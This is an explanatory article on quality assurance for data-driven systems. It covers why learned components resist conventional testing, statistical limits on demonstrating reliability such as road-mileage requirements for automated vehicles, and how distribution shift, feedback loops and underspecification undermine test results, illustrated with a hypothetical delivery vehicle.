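# Quality assurance for data-driven systems

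## Where the behaviour of a data-driven system comes from

Quality assurance is the work of finding out whether a system meets its requirements and its users' needs. For software, it consists mostly of running the program on chosen inputs and reviewing the code. Both practices depend on the assumption that some line of code accounts for whatever the program does, which does not hold for data-driven systems. At least one part of such a system, the learned component, gets its behaviour from the data on which its developers trained it rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. The learned component is often a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training program tunes until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Speech recognisers, fraud filters, chatbots and the obstacle detectors of automated trains can all contain learned components.

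### From written rules to learned ones

*On Testing Data-Intensive Software Systems* (Felderer, Russo and Auer, 2019) distinguishes data-intensive systems from specification-driven ones. In a specification-driven system, people specify the behaviour explicitly and code it in deterministic algorithms, whereas the behaviour of a data-intensive system depends on the data, which also affects design, testing and maintenance. The data-intensive category is broader than that of data-driven systems because it includes big-data pipelines that collect and rearrange records without learning from them, but the same distinction applies to data-driven systems.

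Felderer and Ramler (2021), in *Quality Assurance for AI-based Systems*, describe the development of learned components as a reversal of the usual order of work. Conventional developers start with rules supplied by experts or documents and write a program to implement them. A tester then looks for inputs and expected outputs that would expose a mistake in the implementation. In machine learning, developers start with inputs and labelled outputs, and an algorithm searches for a rule that connects them. Nobody knows at the outset whether it will find one, or how well the rule will fit. A tester then has no specification from which to work out what the system should do with a new input.

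Assurance normally starts from stated requirements and assumptions. With a learned component, many of the assumptions are implicit in the data, and *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) concludes that engineers have to analyse data and system behaviour to find out whether those assumptions hold. For example, training images that show only adults can introduce the assumption that all pedestrians are adults, which no one would write in a requirements document.

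### Behaviour as a function of the whole configuration

Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, puts the point formally. A configuration is a tuple

c = (k, d, f, θ, p, e)

where k is the code, d a snapshot of the data, f the definitions of the features (the transformations that turn raw data into inputs), θ the weights, p any prompts, and e the execution environment, meaning the hardware and software on which everything runs. The observable behaviour is a function B(c) of all of these together. Anyone who wants to reproduce what the system did last March therefore needs all six as they stood last March; the code alone will not do.

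A hypothetical driverless delivery vehicle has a forward camera that feeds a learned pedestrian detector. The detector gives each image a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of a person in the vehicle's path, and a few lines of ordinary code trigger emergency braking when the score passes a threshold. The vehicle can fail by missing a pedestrian, which includes braking too late to stop, or by braking needlessly. The natural unit for counting misses is the encounter, which is one occasion when a person is in the vehicle's path or steps into it. Needless braking is more naturally counted per mile. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its use, for the learned component of a similar system, a pedestrian emergency brake.

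In this vehicle, k includes the braking rule, d the training images, f the resizing and brightness correction, and e the on-board computer with its libraries; p is empty. A change to any of them can change when the vehicle brakes. Compressing the network to fit a cheaper chip alters θ and perhaps e, so engineers who do this need to test the whole vehicle again even if the braking rule is unchanged.

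The same code can behave differently when it is trained on different data. Suppose that the detector measures only an object's height, and that training sets a cut-off halfway between the average heights of the pedestrians and the litter bins in the data. One team trains it on bins that average 0.9 metres and pedestrians of 1.6, 1.7 and 1.8 metres, who average 1.7, so the cut-off is 1.3 metres. A second team runs the same program on the same bins and on pedestrians of 1.1, 1.3 and 1.8 metres, who average 1.4, so the cut-off is 1.15 metres. When a child 1.2 metres tall steps off the kerb, the first vehicle classifies the child as a litter bin and drives on, and the second brakes. A reviewer would find no difference between the two code bases. In Alenezi's notation, training is an operator G that maps the data, the features and the training settings to weights, so different data can give different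 weights and different behaviour. One can tell from a cut-off of 1.3 metres that the first team's data lacked children, but a real network has far more parameters, and nobody can see such a gap by reading its weights.

The surroundings can matter as much as the data. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, works through a recogniser that classifies 95% of cat pictures and 85% of dog pictures correctly. The supplier has promised 90% overall, and the customer hires two experienced testers. One takes 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94%. The other takes 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. So one reports that the promise holds and the other that it does not, about the same system, and neither has made an error of measurement. With dogs and cats in the ratio 3:4, which is roughly the German one, the figure is

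(4/7 × 95%) + (3/7 × 85%) ≈ 90.7%.

Wiesbrock is concerned with the choice of test pictures, but the same calculation applies when a recogniser's owner moves it from a country with mostly cats to one with mostly dogs. Its accuracy drops by several percentage points, though nobody has changed the code, the data or the weights. This is a mild form of distribution shift (a difference between the data of training or testing and the data of use), because the accuracies of 95% and 85% stay the same and only the mix of animals changes. If the new country's dogs look unlike those in the training pictures, these two figures can also change, which is more troublesome.

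Alenezi's environment term, e, covers only the machine. The system's surroundings enter separately, as a probability distribution over inputs that drifts with time. A configuration that met its acceptance criteria at release can therefore stop meeting them later, even if the configuration itself hasn't changed.

### Systems that go on learning

Neither case involves a system that learns while in service. In the *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus*, published by the international testers' board ISTQB, Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues (2026) distinguish locked systems from adaptive ones. A locked system's weights stay as they were at release until someone retrains it; the syllabus gives lane detection and traffic-sign recognition in cars as typical uses. An adaptive system, such as a shop's recommender that follows its customers' shifting tastes, changes its own behaviour in use, in ways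 nobody can predict in detail. Chatbots built on language models fall between the two, since their makers usually deploy them locked and replace them periodically.

In a locked system, c stays fixed while the world changes. In an adaptive system both change, and testing may itself change the system. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues treat an updated locked system as a new system that must be tested again, but this rule makes little sense for a system that updates itself every hour.

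Felderer and Ramler blur this line somewhat when they call learned components data-driven because their behaviour is non-deterministic and statistical and changes as new data arrives. A locked network, such as the one in the delivery vehicle, is largely deterministic. Given the same image, it will nearly always return the same score, apart from small variations due to rounding and parallel hardware. It is still data-driven because its rule was learned from data, and a repeatable mistake still endangers the child in front of the first vehicle.

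### What testers mean by their words

A failure is unwanted behaviour, and a fault is the defect that caused it. Felderer and colleagues locate faults in the software and usually trace them to human error in specification, design or coding. This definition does not quite fit a learned component. The vehicle that drove on failed even though every line of its code does what the programmer intended, and the closest thing to a fault is a gap in the training images. Wiesbrock points out that engineers cannot repair a network by finding the branch where it went wrong and correcting it. They can collect better data and retrain, but this changes weights throughout the network and may make previously correct answers wrong.

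Verification is confirmation by objective evidence that a system fulfils its specified requirements, according to the International Electrotechnical Commission's definition in Electropedia's *verification* entry. Validation is the same kind of confirmation for the requirements of a specific intended use, according to imbus' *The software testing technical terms*, a glossary that follows the ISO 9000 quality standard. Suppose the delivery vehicle's specification requires the detector to classify every picture in a stored set correctly, and the pictures show only adults or bins. The first team's detector passes verification against that requirement, but it would fail validation for a street with a school, where it must also recognise children.

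Machine-learning engineers and software engineers use some of the same words differently, which confuses mixed teams. To a software engineer, testing means running a system to reveal defects, whereas in machine learning it commonly means measuring a trained network's accuracy on data held back from training. A "validation set" in machine learning is the data on which developers compare and tune candidate networks. A network can go through both steps without anyone having validated it in the software engineer's sense.

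Dynamic testing executes the system and observes its behaviour. Static testing examines code, designs, data or documents without executing anything. In a dynamic test, an oracle decides whether the observed output is right. The oracle may be a stored expected value, a formula or a person, and its verdict is pass, fail or inconclusive. A trustworthy oracle is often hard to find for learned components, which is known as the oracle problem. Even with a perfect oracle, as the Carnegie Mellon textbook chapter *Quality Assurance Basics* notes, tests can find defects but cannot guarantee correctness, because they sample a few executions out of infinitely many.

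The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the system has to work. For road vehicles, *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a vocabulary entry from the British standards body BSI, includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. One example in Standardland's *ODD* entry, which suits the delivery vehicle well, limits driving to a defined area, daylight and at most 25 miles per hour. Under guidance from the University of York, developers then have to show that the vehicle operates safely inside the domain, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and reaches a safe state when that happens. If they cannot show that it is safe enough, they may have to restrict the domain further, for example by excluding rain.

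The operational profile also records how often each condition or input occurs in real use, as a probability distribution. Reliability engineers developed the idea in the 1980s so that tests would resemble use. For the delivery vehicle, one might assume that of every 100 encounters with a pedestrian, 80 happen in dry weather, 15 in rain and 5 against a low sun. A second district could have the same domain but twice the rain, and the same vehicle would then have a different failure probability per encounter, for the same reason as in the cats and dogs example. Wiesbrock objects on this ground to combinatorial test design, which spreads a limited number of tests roughly evenly over combinations of conditions. An even spread is useful for finding failures in rare conditions, but it doesn't estimate how often the customer will see a failure.

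### Three dimensions of testing, and what data added to them

Felderer and colleagues classify any test along three dimensions: how much of the system it covers (level), what it is meant to determine (objective), and whether and how the system runs during the test (execution). Measuring how many milliseconds the pedestrian detector needs per image is a component-level, non-functional, dynamic test. When they extended the scheme to data-intensive systems, they added at least one value to each dimension.

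| Dimension | Traditional values | Added for data-intensive systems | The addition in the delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Component, integration, system | Algorithm; system-of-systems | The detector's learning algorithm in isolation; the vehicle among other automated vehicles |
| Objective | Functional, non-functional | Data quality | Whether the labels on the training images are correct |
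| Execution | Static, dynamic | Runtime monitoring | Watching the camera feed during deliveries |

Runtime monitoring has a separate entry because it is passive. In a dynamic test, the tester chooses the inputs, while a monitor observes whatever inputs the system receives in operation. There was little evidence under the scheme in 2019. An exploratory search by Felderer and colleagues found 133 papers, but only 16 were relevant, and none of those dealt with testing for the speed at which data arrives.

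Later documents keep the additions but classify them differently. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues treat input data testing and testing of the trained network as two test levels, alongside component and system testing. ISO/IEC (2025) issued a technical specification in November 2025 that applies the general software-testing standards to AI. The contents list of its final draft includes specialist data-quality tests and specialist AI-model tests as test types. Whether data quality is classed as an objective, a level or a type matters little for planning, because all three schemes call for separate testing of the data, which a conventional plan built around code would omit.

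### What each method examines

Assurance methods examine different things, but results from one often guide another. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes how formal analysis can direct tests towards critical regions, and how tests around known failure modes can set a monitor's alert thresholds. In a dissertation on autonomous vehicles, Mauritz uses simulation results to inform monitoring on the road, and monitoring results to inform simulation.

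Dynamic testing examines what the system, or one part of it, does with inputs a tester has chosen. Simulation examines the system's behaviour in computed surroundings, so it covers encounters that would be too dangerous or too rare to collect on the road, as *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) notes. Static analysis examines the code, the data and sometimes the weights without running the system. Model-based development examines a system model, which is an explicit description written by engineers. Mazak, Wolny and Wimmer compare this model to a blueprint of structure and desired behaviour in *On the Need for Data-Based Model-Driven Engineering* (2019). Runtime monitoring examines the system and its surroundings during use. It can miss a broken assumption about those surroundings if nobody wrote the assumption down at design time,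 as Aniculaesei warns in a thesis on automated safety-critical systems.

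## How much testing before release can prove

Tests can show that a system fails rarely, though they cannot guarantee that it never fails, as long as there are enough trials and they resemble real use. A few hundred trials can rule out a failure rate of one in a hundred. For the rarest and worst failures, such as deaths on the road, developers usually need far more trials than they can run before release.

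### From clean trials to a bound

Suppose that the delivery vehicle has an unknown probability p of missing the pedestrian in any one encounter, that p is the same every time, and that encounters are independent of one another. The chance that the vehicle gets through n encounters without a miss is then (1 − p)^n. A vehicle that misses one pedestrian in 100 would get through 300 encounters cleanly only about 5% of the time. So a tester who has watched 300 clean encounters can rule out a miss rate of 1 in 100 or worse, with at most a 5% risk of passing a vehicle that bad. To find the number of trials for any other bound p, set the chance of a clean run to 5% and solve for n:

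(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works for small p, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, tabulate both confidence levels for users of IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems. A claim of less than one failure in 10,000 demands requires 30,000 failure-free demands at 95% confidence and 46,000 at 99%.

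If the delivery vehicle may miss at most one pedestrian in 10,000 encounters, its makers need 30,000 encounters without a miss. Ten prototypes with 50 encounters a day each would complete these in 60 days. If the requirement is one in 10 million, the same ten prototypes need 164 years. A single miss raises the multiplier from 3 to about 4.7, so the shorter trial grows to about 47,000 encounters. That assumes the makers don't change the detector after the miss. If they retrain it, the configuration is new and, strictly, they have to start counting again.

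The 95% means that a vehicle with a miss rate at or above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean run. Ladkin and Littlewood interpret it as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true, but nobody can calculate that chance from the test results alone, because it also depends on how likely the claim was to be true before the test.

### Requirements that testing cannot reach

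In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, worked out what this means for life-critical systems. The system in their example has a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure per 10-hour mission, so its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. They then calculated how long testers would have to wait, on average, to see one failure.

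| Copies running at once | Expected test duration |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli thought cost would rarely allow more than 10 copies. Even these durations are too short for a proper demonstration, because they are based on 1/p, the average wait for one failure. A failure-free demonstration at 95% confidence takes three times as long.

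In practice, developers repair a program when it fails and carry on testing. Reliability growth models use the record of failures and repairs to predict how reliable the latest version is, but showing very high reliability this way still takes far too much testing. Butler and Finelli tried one such model on published data from six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.00077 over six recorded stages of repair. At ten inputs a second, the 10-hour mission requires a probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, which the fitted curve reached after 23 repairs. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it would take 340,000 years of testing in real time. Across the six programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures also assume that the curve continues for eleven orders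 of magnitude beyond the data. With a learned component, the failure probability may not even fall steadily, because each repair means retraining.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same requirement takes 16 days. This helps less with the delivery vehicle's detector, because someone still has to collect 30 million separate encounters with pedestrians and decide the right answer for each. A computer could then process the stored encounters in 35 days, at a tenth of a second each, instead of the 164 years a vehicle would need on the road. Butler and Finelli also rejected the idea of multiplying together the small failure probabilities of separately written versions, because the versions may fail together.

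Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, came to a similar conclusion by asking how much a test should change an engineer's beliefs. If an engineer starts out treating all failure rates as equally plausible and then sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure, they should give it only an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, and about one chance in 1,000 of lasting a million. An engineer who trusts the development method can be more optimistic. However, to believe after those 1,000 hours that the system has an even chance of lasting a million, the engineer must have believed it, or very nearly, before the test. In one of their examples, the chance before the test has to be 46%, so the test raises it by only four percentage points.

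In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their earlier work and thought its message still held, though faster computers had made much longer tests feasible on emulators. When millions of simulated demands are available, the doubt shifts to whether the test equipment and the oracle are correct. They also noted that they had never set a fixed limit, though other researchers often cite them for one of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can pay for.

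Road vehicles face a much weaker requirement than Butler and Finelli's example. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, uses the formula above to calculate that showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle's death rate is no higher than this would take 275 million miles without a death. Even in this best case, a hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years.

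Less severe outcomes require far fewer test miles. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a vehicle matches that rate. Accepting a lower confidence level also reduces the distance. Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% for components, which would reduce the 275 million miles to 64 million. They concluded that road testing alone cannot establish a vehicle's death rate before release, so developers also need other evidence, and scenario-based testing is one candidate.

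### Where the premises fail

The 3/p rule holds only if the vehicle's surroundings and software stay the same, the trials are independent, and someone notices every failure. Testing on public roads doesn't fully meet any of these conditions.

A change in the operational profile alone can make the vehicle fail its requirement. Suppose that the delivery vehicle misses one pedestrian in 100,000 in dry weather, one in 10,000 in rain and one in 1,000 against a low sun. With the profile assumed earlier (80, 15 and 5 encounters in every 100), it misses about 0.7 in 10,000 and meets the requirement. In a district whose streets run east to west, the low sun might account for 10 encounters in 100 and dry weather for 75. The same vehicle would then miss about 1.2 in 10,000 and fail the requirement.

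Ladkin and Littlewood therefore ask for the distribution of inputs in future use to be identical, not just similar, to the one in the operating records. One of their examples is software with a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. The combination of inputs that switches this mode on never appears in the operating records. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces that combination, the software will occasionally fail, even though the two input distributions are otherwise the same. In another case, developers assured the assessors that a program did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

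Taken literally, this condition would disqualify every road vehicle. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Strigini (2025) accepts that the assumptions of constancy are normally wrong but defends the calculation as a best case. If a developer's mileage is too small to support a claim even when every mile counts in full, it is certainly too small in reality. That seems right, so the formula is better at refuting safety claims than at establishing them.

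Software changes are just as much of a problem for testing. If Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars received a new version every six months, each version would cover about 11 million miles. Driving that distance without a death supports an upper bound of 27 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 25 times the human rate. A developer can combine the mileage from different versions only by arguing that the later ones are at least as safe as the earlier ones, which the mileage itself does not show.

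Independence fails when mistakes come in clusters. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of a sudden change in driving conditions that makes a vehicle commit several errors in a row. The delivery vehicle might collect its 30,000 encounters in two dry months, mostly with the same few hundred commuters, and these would provide much less evidence than 30,000 independent draws from the profile. Salako and Zhao found that when independence is in doubt, a clean record can even count against the system. Each success raises confidence at first, but as the run gets longer, easy conditions become a more plausible explanation for it, and an assessor who started with too little confidence ends up with less.

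Testing can also miss failures that nobody notices. When the delivery vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian who jumps back in time, nobody is hurt and the log may show an ordinary drive. If engineers notice only half of these missed detections, 30,000 apparently clean encounters support an upper bound of 2 missed detections in 10,000 encounters instead of 1. Deaths and serious injuries are hard to overlook, which is a good reason to count them, but bounding their rate also takes the most miles of driving.

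### What confidence before the test can add

Engineers developing a road vehicle know more about it than its test mileage. They have reviewed the design, tested the parts and perhaps added a simple emergency stop that they can verify by conventional means. Bayesian inference can take account of this knowledge. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates before the test, and updates it with the results. However, few engineers can justify a complete distribution, and when a test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the details of the one they choose.

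Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial description of the assessor's prior beliefs. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the assessor states an engineering goal ε for the failure rate, a confidence θ that the vehicle already meets it, and a lower limit on the failure rate of any real vehicle. Infinitely many priors are consistent with these statements. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence, after the test, that the failure rate is within the required bound p, and reports that confidence.

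For a test without failures, the worst prior has a simple form. It puts the whole of θ exactly at the goal, so that the good vehicle is no better than promised. It puts the remaining doubt, 1 − θ, just above p, because a vehicle that only barely fails the requirement is the hardest to expose by testing. Bayes' theorem then gives the number of miles for 95% confidence, to a close approximation:

n ≈ ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

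In the main example, p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the goal is to be a hundred times safer. An assessor who is 90% confident before testing that the system meets the goal needs 69 million fatality-free miles, instead of the 275 million required by the other method, while one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million. By this formula, the two methods agree when the assessor's prior confidence is close to one half, and an assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no road test.

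The result therefore depends on whether the 90% is credible. Zhao and colleagues suggest deriving it from the track records of earlier systems that passed the same kind of verification, as the share that proved free of safety faults after long use. Such records might exist for a simple emergency stop, but they mostly don't for a learned component, and 90% confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers is a lot to assume before its first road test. The method also can't support a claim that the system is safer than the goal, however long the test.

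The idea is more practical for modest requirements. If the delivery vehicle's makers are 90% confident that it misses no more than one pedestrian in a million, they need about 7,500 encounters without a miss to support the bound of one in 10,000, instead of the 30,000 the classical formula requires.

Zhao and colleagues also consider a move to a second city, or to a new software version, after 69 million fatality-free miles with the first. If the assessor is certain that the new city or version is at least as safe as the old one, the old miles count in full and no more are needed. At 99% confidence, the new one needs about 19 million miles of its own. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the original 69 million, because the assessor's strong belief that the old one meets a very demanding goal does not carry over. The assessor believes only that the new one is probably no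 worse than the old one.

### When something does fail

The advantage disappears once people have died. To compare methods, Zhao and colleagues suppose a fleet has had 43 deaths and its owner wants to show a death rate 20% below the human one. The classical calculation requires about 5 billion miles, and two standard Bayesian priors require a little over 6 billion. The conservative method, with the same 90% prior confidence as before, requires 79 billion. With a single death and a stricter bound of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, it requires 3.9 billion, compared with roughly 1 billion for the standard priors.

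This happens because the worst prior changes with the evidence. After a death, a sceptic moves the good vehicle from the engineering goal to the floor, which in this example is 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile. A death is so unlikely at that rate that each one is very strong evidence that the vehicle is the bad one. The figure of 79 billion miles therefore depends a good deal on the exact floor, which hardly anyone could defend. With a floor of 10⁻¹², the same formula gives about 45 billion. The 79 billion is not a measurement, but both distances are too long to drive in testing, so the practical conclusion still holds.

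The conclusions an assessor can draw also depend on how much detail the log records about failures. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) applies the method to a safety monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. A detailed log gives the number of each, while a coarse log gives only the total. Both logs lead to the same result as long as nothing fails. After one failure, an assessor with the coarse log can regain the lost confidence with a finite number of further successes, but an assessor who knows which type occurred, and who has assumed only a lower bound on the total failure probability, can never regain it.

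The delivery vehicle example suggests why. A sceptic may hold that if the detector is good, its rare failures are all needless braking and it practically never misses a person. The assessor's stated beliefs don't exclude this view. One recorded miss then rules out the hypothesis that the detector is good, and no number of later successes can restore it. If the assessor can also justify a separate floor for each type of failure, confidence can recover, but slowly. In one case, with about 9 × 10¹¹ clean classifications before the failure, recovery took about 10¹³ more, a thousand times as many as the coarse log suggested.

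So an assessor with a coarse log can do a worst-case calculation, believe the result is cautious, and still claim more than a colleague with better records could. As a remedy, Salako and Muhammad suggest repeating the calculation for every possible split of the failures into types and keeping the lowest answer. They use illustrative failure targets and do not translate them into accidents per mile. The infinite penalty also comes from a prior that few engineers would hold. Still, recording the type of each failure is useful for other reasons, although it can be difficult. If the monitor intervenes and nothing bad happens, engineers have to reconstruct what the vehicle would have done without the intervention to tell whether it was necessary.

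### Waymo's 270 million miles

Kalra and Paddock's 400-year figure assumes a fleet of 100 test cars, which now looks small. Derek Jones, writing on the same mailing list as Strigini, called the figure silly because 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini answered that 100 cars is a reasonable fleet for someone deciding whether to allow mass operation, and that assuming 100,000 changes the question because it means someone has already allowed mass operation.

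The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars had covered more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March. In September it published an update covering Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, which gave a total of more than 270 million miles by the end of June. The company counts 82% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or worse, regardless of who was at fault.

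The injury figures are strong evidence. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than its benchmark predicts, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. Chance cannot explain a gap that large, so any serious doubt has to concern the benchmark, which Waymo calculated itself. Human crash data and Waymo's data come from different sources. In a comment that Waymo published, Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan's transportation research institute said that Waymo's methods pay significant attention to this problem. Human drivers also fail to report many minor crashes, but a benchmark that did not correct for this would make Waymo look worse. Even if the benchmark were double the true figure, Waymo would still have about 64% fewer injury crashes.

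Crashes with serious or fatal injuries are much rarer. The June figures imply that Waymo had about three, when human drivers would be expected to have about 50, which is still a clear difference. In Atlanta alone, Waymo had none when human drivers would be expected to have 1.2, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would also have none about 30% of the time.

Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles applies only if nobody has died, so Waymo's 270 million miles are not enough to show that it has nearly finished the demonstration. Waymo's two announcements count fatal crashes together with those that caused serious injuries, so they don't show whether this condition is met. With one death the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and with two to about 578 million. The human death rate used to calculate these figures is a national average over all roads and vehicles,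 including motorcycles, whose death rate per mile is about 20 times higher. A fair comparison for robotaxis in five metropolitan areas would need a different rate and therefore a different mileage.

More importantly, most of this evidence did not exist when someone had to decide whether to let the cars carry passengers. Strigini compares this to aviation, where regulators can see in retrospect that most large airliners have had few accidents, but at certification have to judge whether a new type will also have few.

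The system also changed over the 270 million miles. Waymo said in June that the operating environment had "changed substantially" since its previous analysis, with airport service and a larger service area in the Bay Area, and it took the steady results as a sign of robustness. That inference is fair for injury crashes. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in June, the benchmark predicts about 15 injury crashes a week and the fleet has about three, so a marked deterioration after an update would show within weeks. Driving the 275 million miles needed for evidence on deaths would take about 16 months at that pace, and the software and surroundings would have to stay largely the same throughout. In July 2026, Waymo was preparing driverless operation in four more cities and had begun autonomous tests of a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board.

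## Why test results stop holding when data or surroundings change

A change in the operational profile, such as more driving into a low sun, is only one way a correct test result can stop holding after release.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Statisticians describe inputs and their right answers together with a joint distribution P(x, y). Here x is an input, such as a camera image, and y is the right answer for it, such as "person" or "no person". The distribution can be factored in two ways:

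P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

There are two ways to factor the joint probability of an input and its answer. The first multiplies how often the input occurs by how likely the answer is for that input. The second multiplies how often the answer occurs by how likely the input is among cases with that answer. The common names for distribution shift depend on which factor changes.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same. If the delivery vehicle moves to a foggy harbour district, its images become greyer, but the correct label for any given image does not change. The old labels remain valid, so a tester can estimate performance in the new district by weighting each old test case by P_new(x)/P_old(x), the ratio of its new frequency to its old one. This fails if the old tests contained no fog, because there are no foggy images to weight.

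In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. In Wiesbrock's example of cats and dogs, only the ratio of the animals changes. Label shift can affect the share of alarms that are justified more than it affects accuracy. Suppose the vehicle brakes for 99% of the people in its path and, wrongly, for 1% of the other objects. If one object in ten is a person, 92% of its braking is justified. During the school holidays, when perhaps one object in a hundred is a person, only half of its braking is justified, even though the detector recognises people and other objects as well as before.

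Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), so the same input now has a different right answer. Suppose the vehicle has a second learned component, which predicts whether someone waiting at the kerb will step out. The town then gives pedestrians priority at crossings, and people who used to wait start to walk. The images look the same as last year's, but last year's labels are wrong for them. Reweighting the old tests doesn't correct the labels, so someone has to collect new ones.

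Many practitioners use "concept drift" more loosely to mean any change over time. A real move to a new city usually combines all three kinds of change.

### How a rare condition changes the average

Suppose that an early prototype of the delivery vehicle misses 1% of pedestrians in ordinary conditions and 40% in fog. Where fog accounts for 0.1% of encounters, the overall miss rate per encounter is

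0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 40% ≈ 1.04%

In the harbour district, where fog accounts for 5% of encounters, it is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95%

The miss rate has almost tripled without any change to the vehicle. A tester who knows the miss rates with and without fog can calculate the overall rate for any district from how often it has fog, because each extra percentage point of fog adds 0.39 percentage points to the overall rate.

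The 40% miss rate in fog is hard to discover. In 1,000 encounters drawn from the original profile, one on average takes place in fog, and there is a 37% chance that none does. The tester should expect 10.4 misses instead of 10, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Staging 30 encounters in fog would produce about 12 misses and make the problem obvious, but someone would first have to think of testing in fog.

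### Systems that change their own data

A system can also change the data it later receives or learns from, which creates a feedback loop. For example, pedestrians who notice that an automated delivery vehicle always brakes for them may step out in front of it more readily. The vehicle then encounters pedestrians more often and more suddenly than it did in tests.

Another loop runs through the training data. Suppose the vehicle stores images only when it brakes for a person, and its makers retrain the detector on those images. Of 100 encounters in the harbour district, five take place in fog, and the vehicle detects and stores three of them. It stores about 94 of the other 95. Fog therefore makes up about 3% of the stored encounters instead of 5%, so it is underrepresented in the next detector's training data. Worse, the stored data include none of the pedestrians the current detector missed,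 so that detector would get a nearly perfect score on them.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) analyses a loop of this kind. If a program sends officers to the district where it predicts the most crime, and the crimes they discover there become its new data, it can keep sending them to the same district whatever the true crime rates. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) treats the general case, in which the data distribution depends on the deployed model's weights. It proves that repeated retraining converges if the distribution responds weakly enough to the weights and the training objective is well behaved. With a stronger response, retraining may never converge. Even when retraining converges, the resulting system may not be the best available, because each round only fits the data that the previous version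 produced.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even before the data or surroundings change, a test score may not show how a trained network will behave. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller, Moldovan et al., 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Which network the developers get may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples.

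One detector for the delivery vehicle might rely on the shape of legs and another mainly on height. The first misses 1% of pedestrians, whether adults or children. The second misses 0.6% of adults and 40% of children. If children make up 1% of the test encounters, the second detector misses 0.99 × 0.6% + 0.01 × 40% ≈ 1% overall, so both detectors get about the same test result. On a street with a school, where half of the pedestrians are children, the first still misses 1%, but the second misses about 20%.

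D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random seed. The copies had almost identical accuracy on the ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied more than ten times as much on pixelated versions. Networks that graded eye disease in retinal photographs also did about equally well on familiar types of photographs, but their performance differed more on photographs from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

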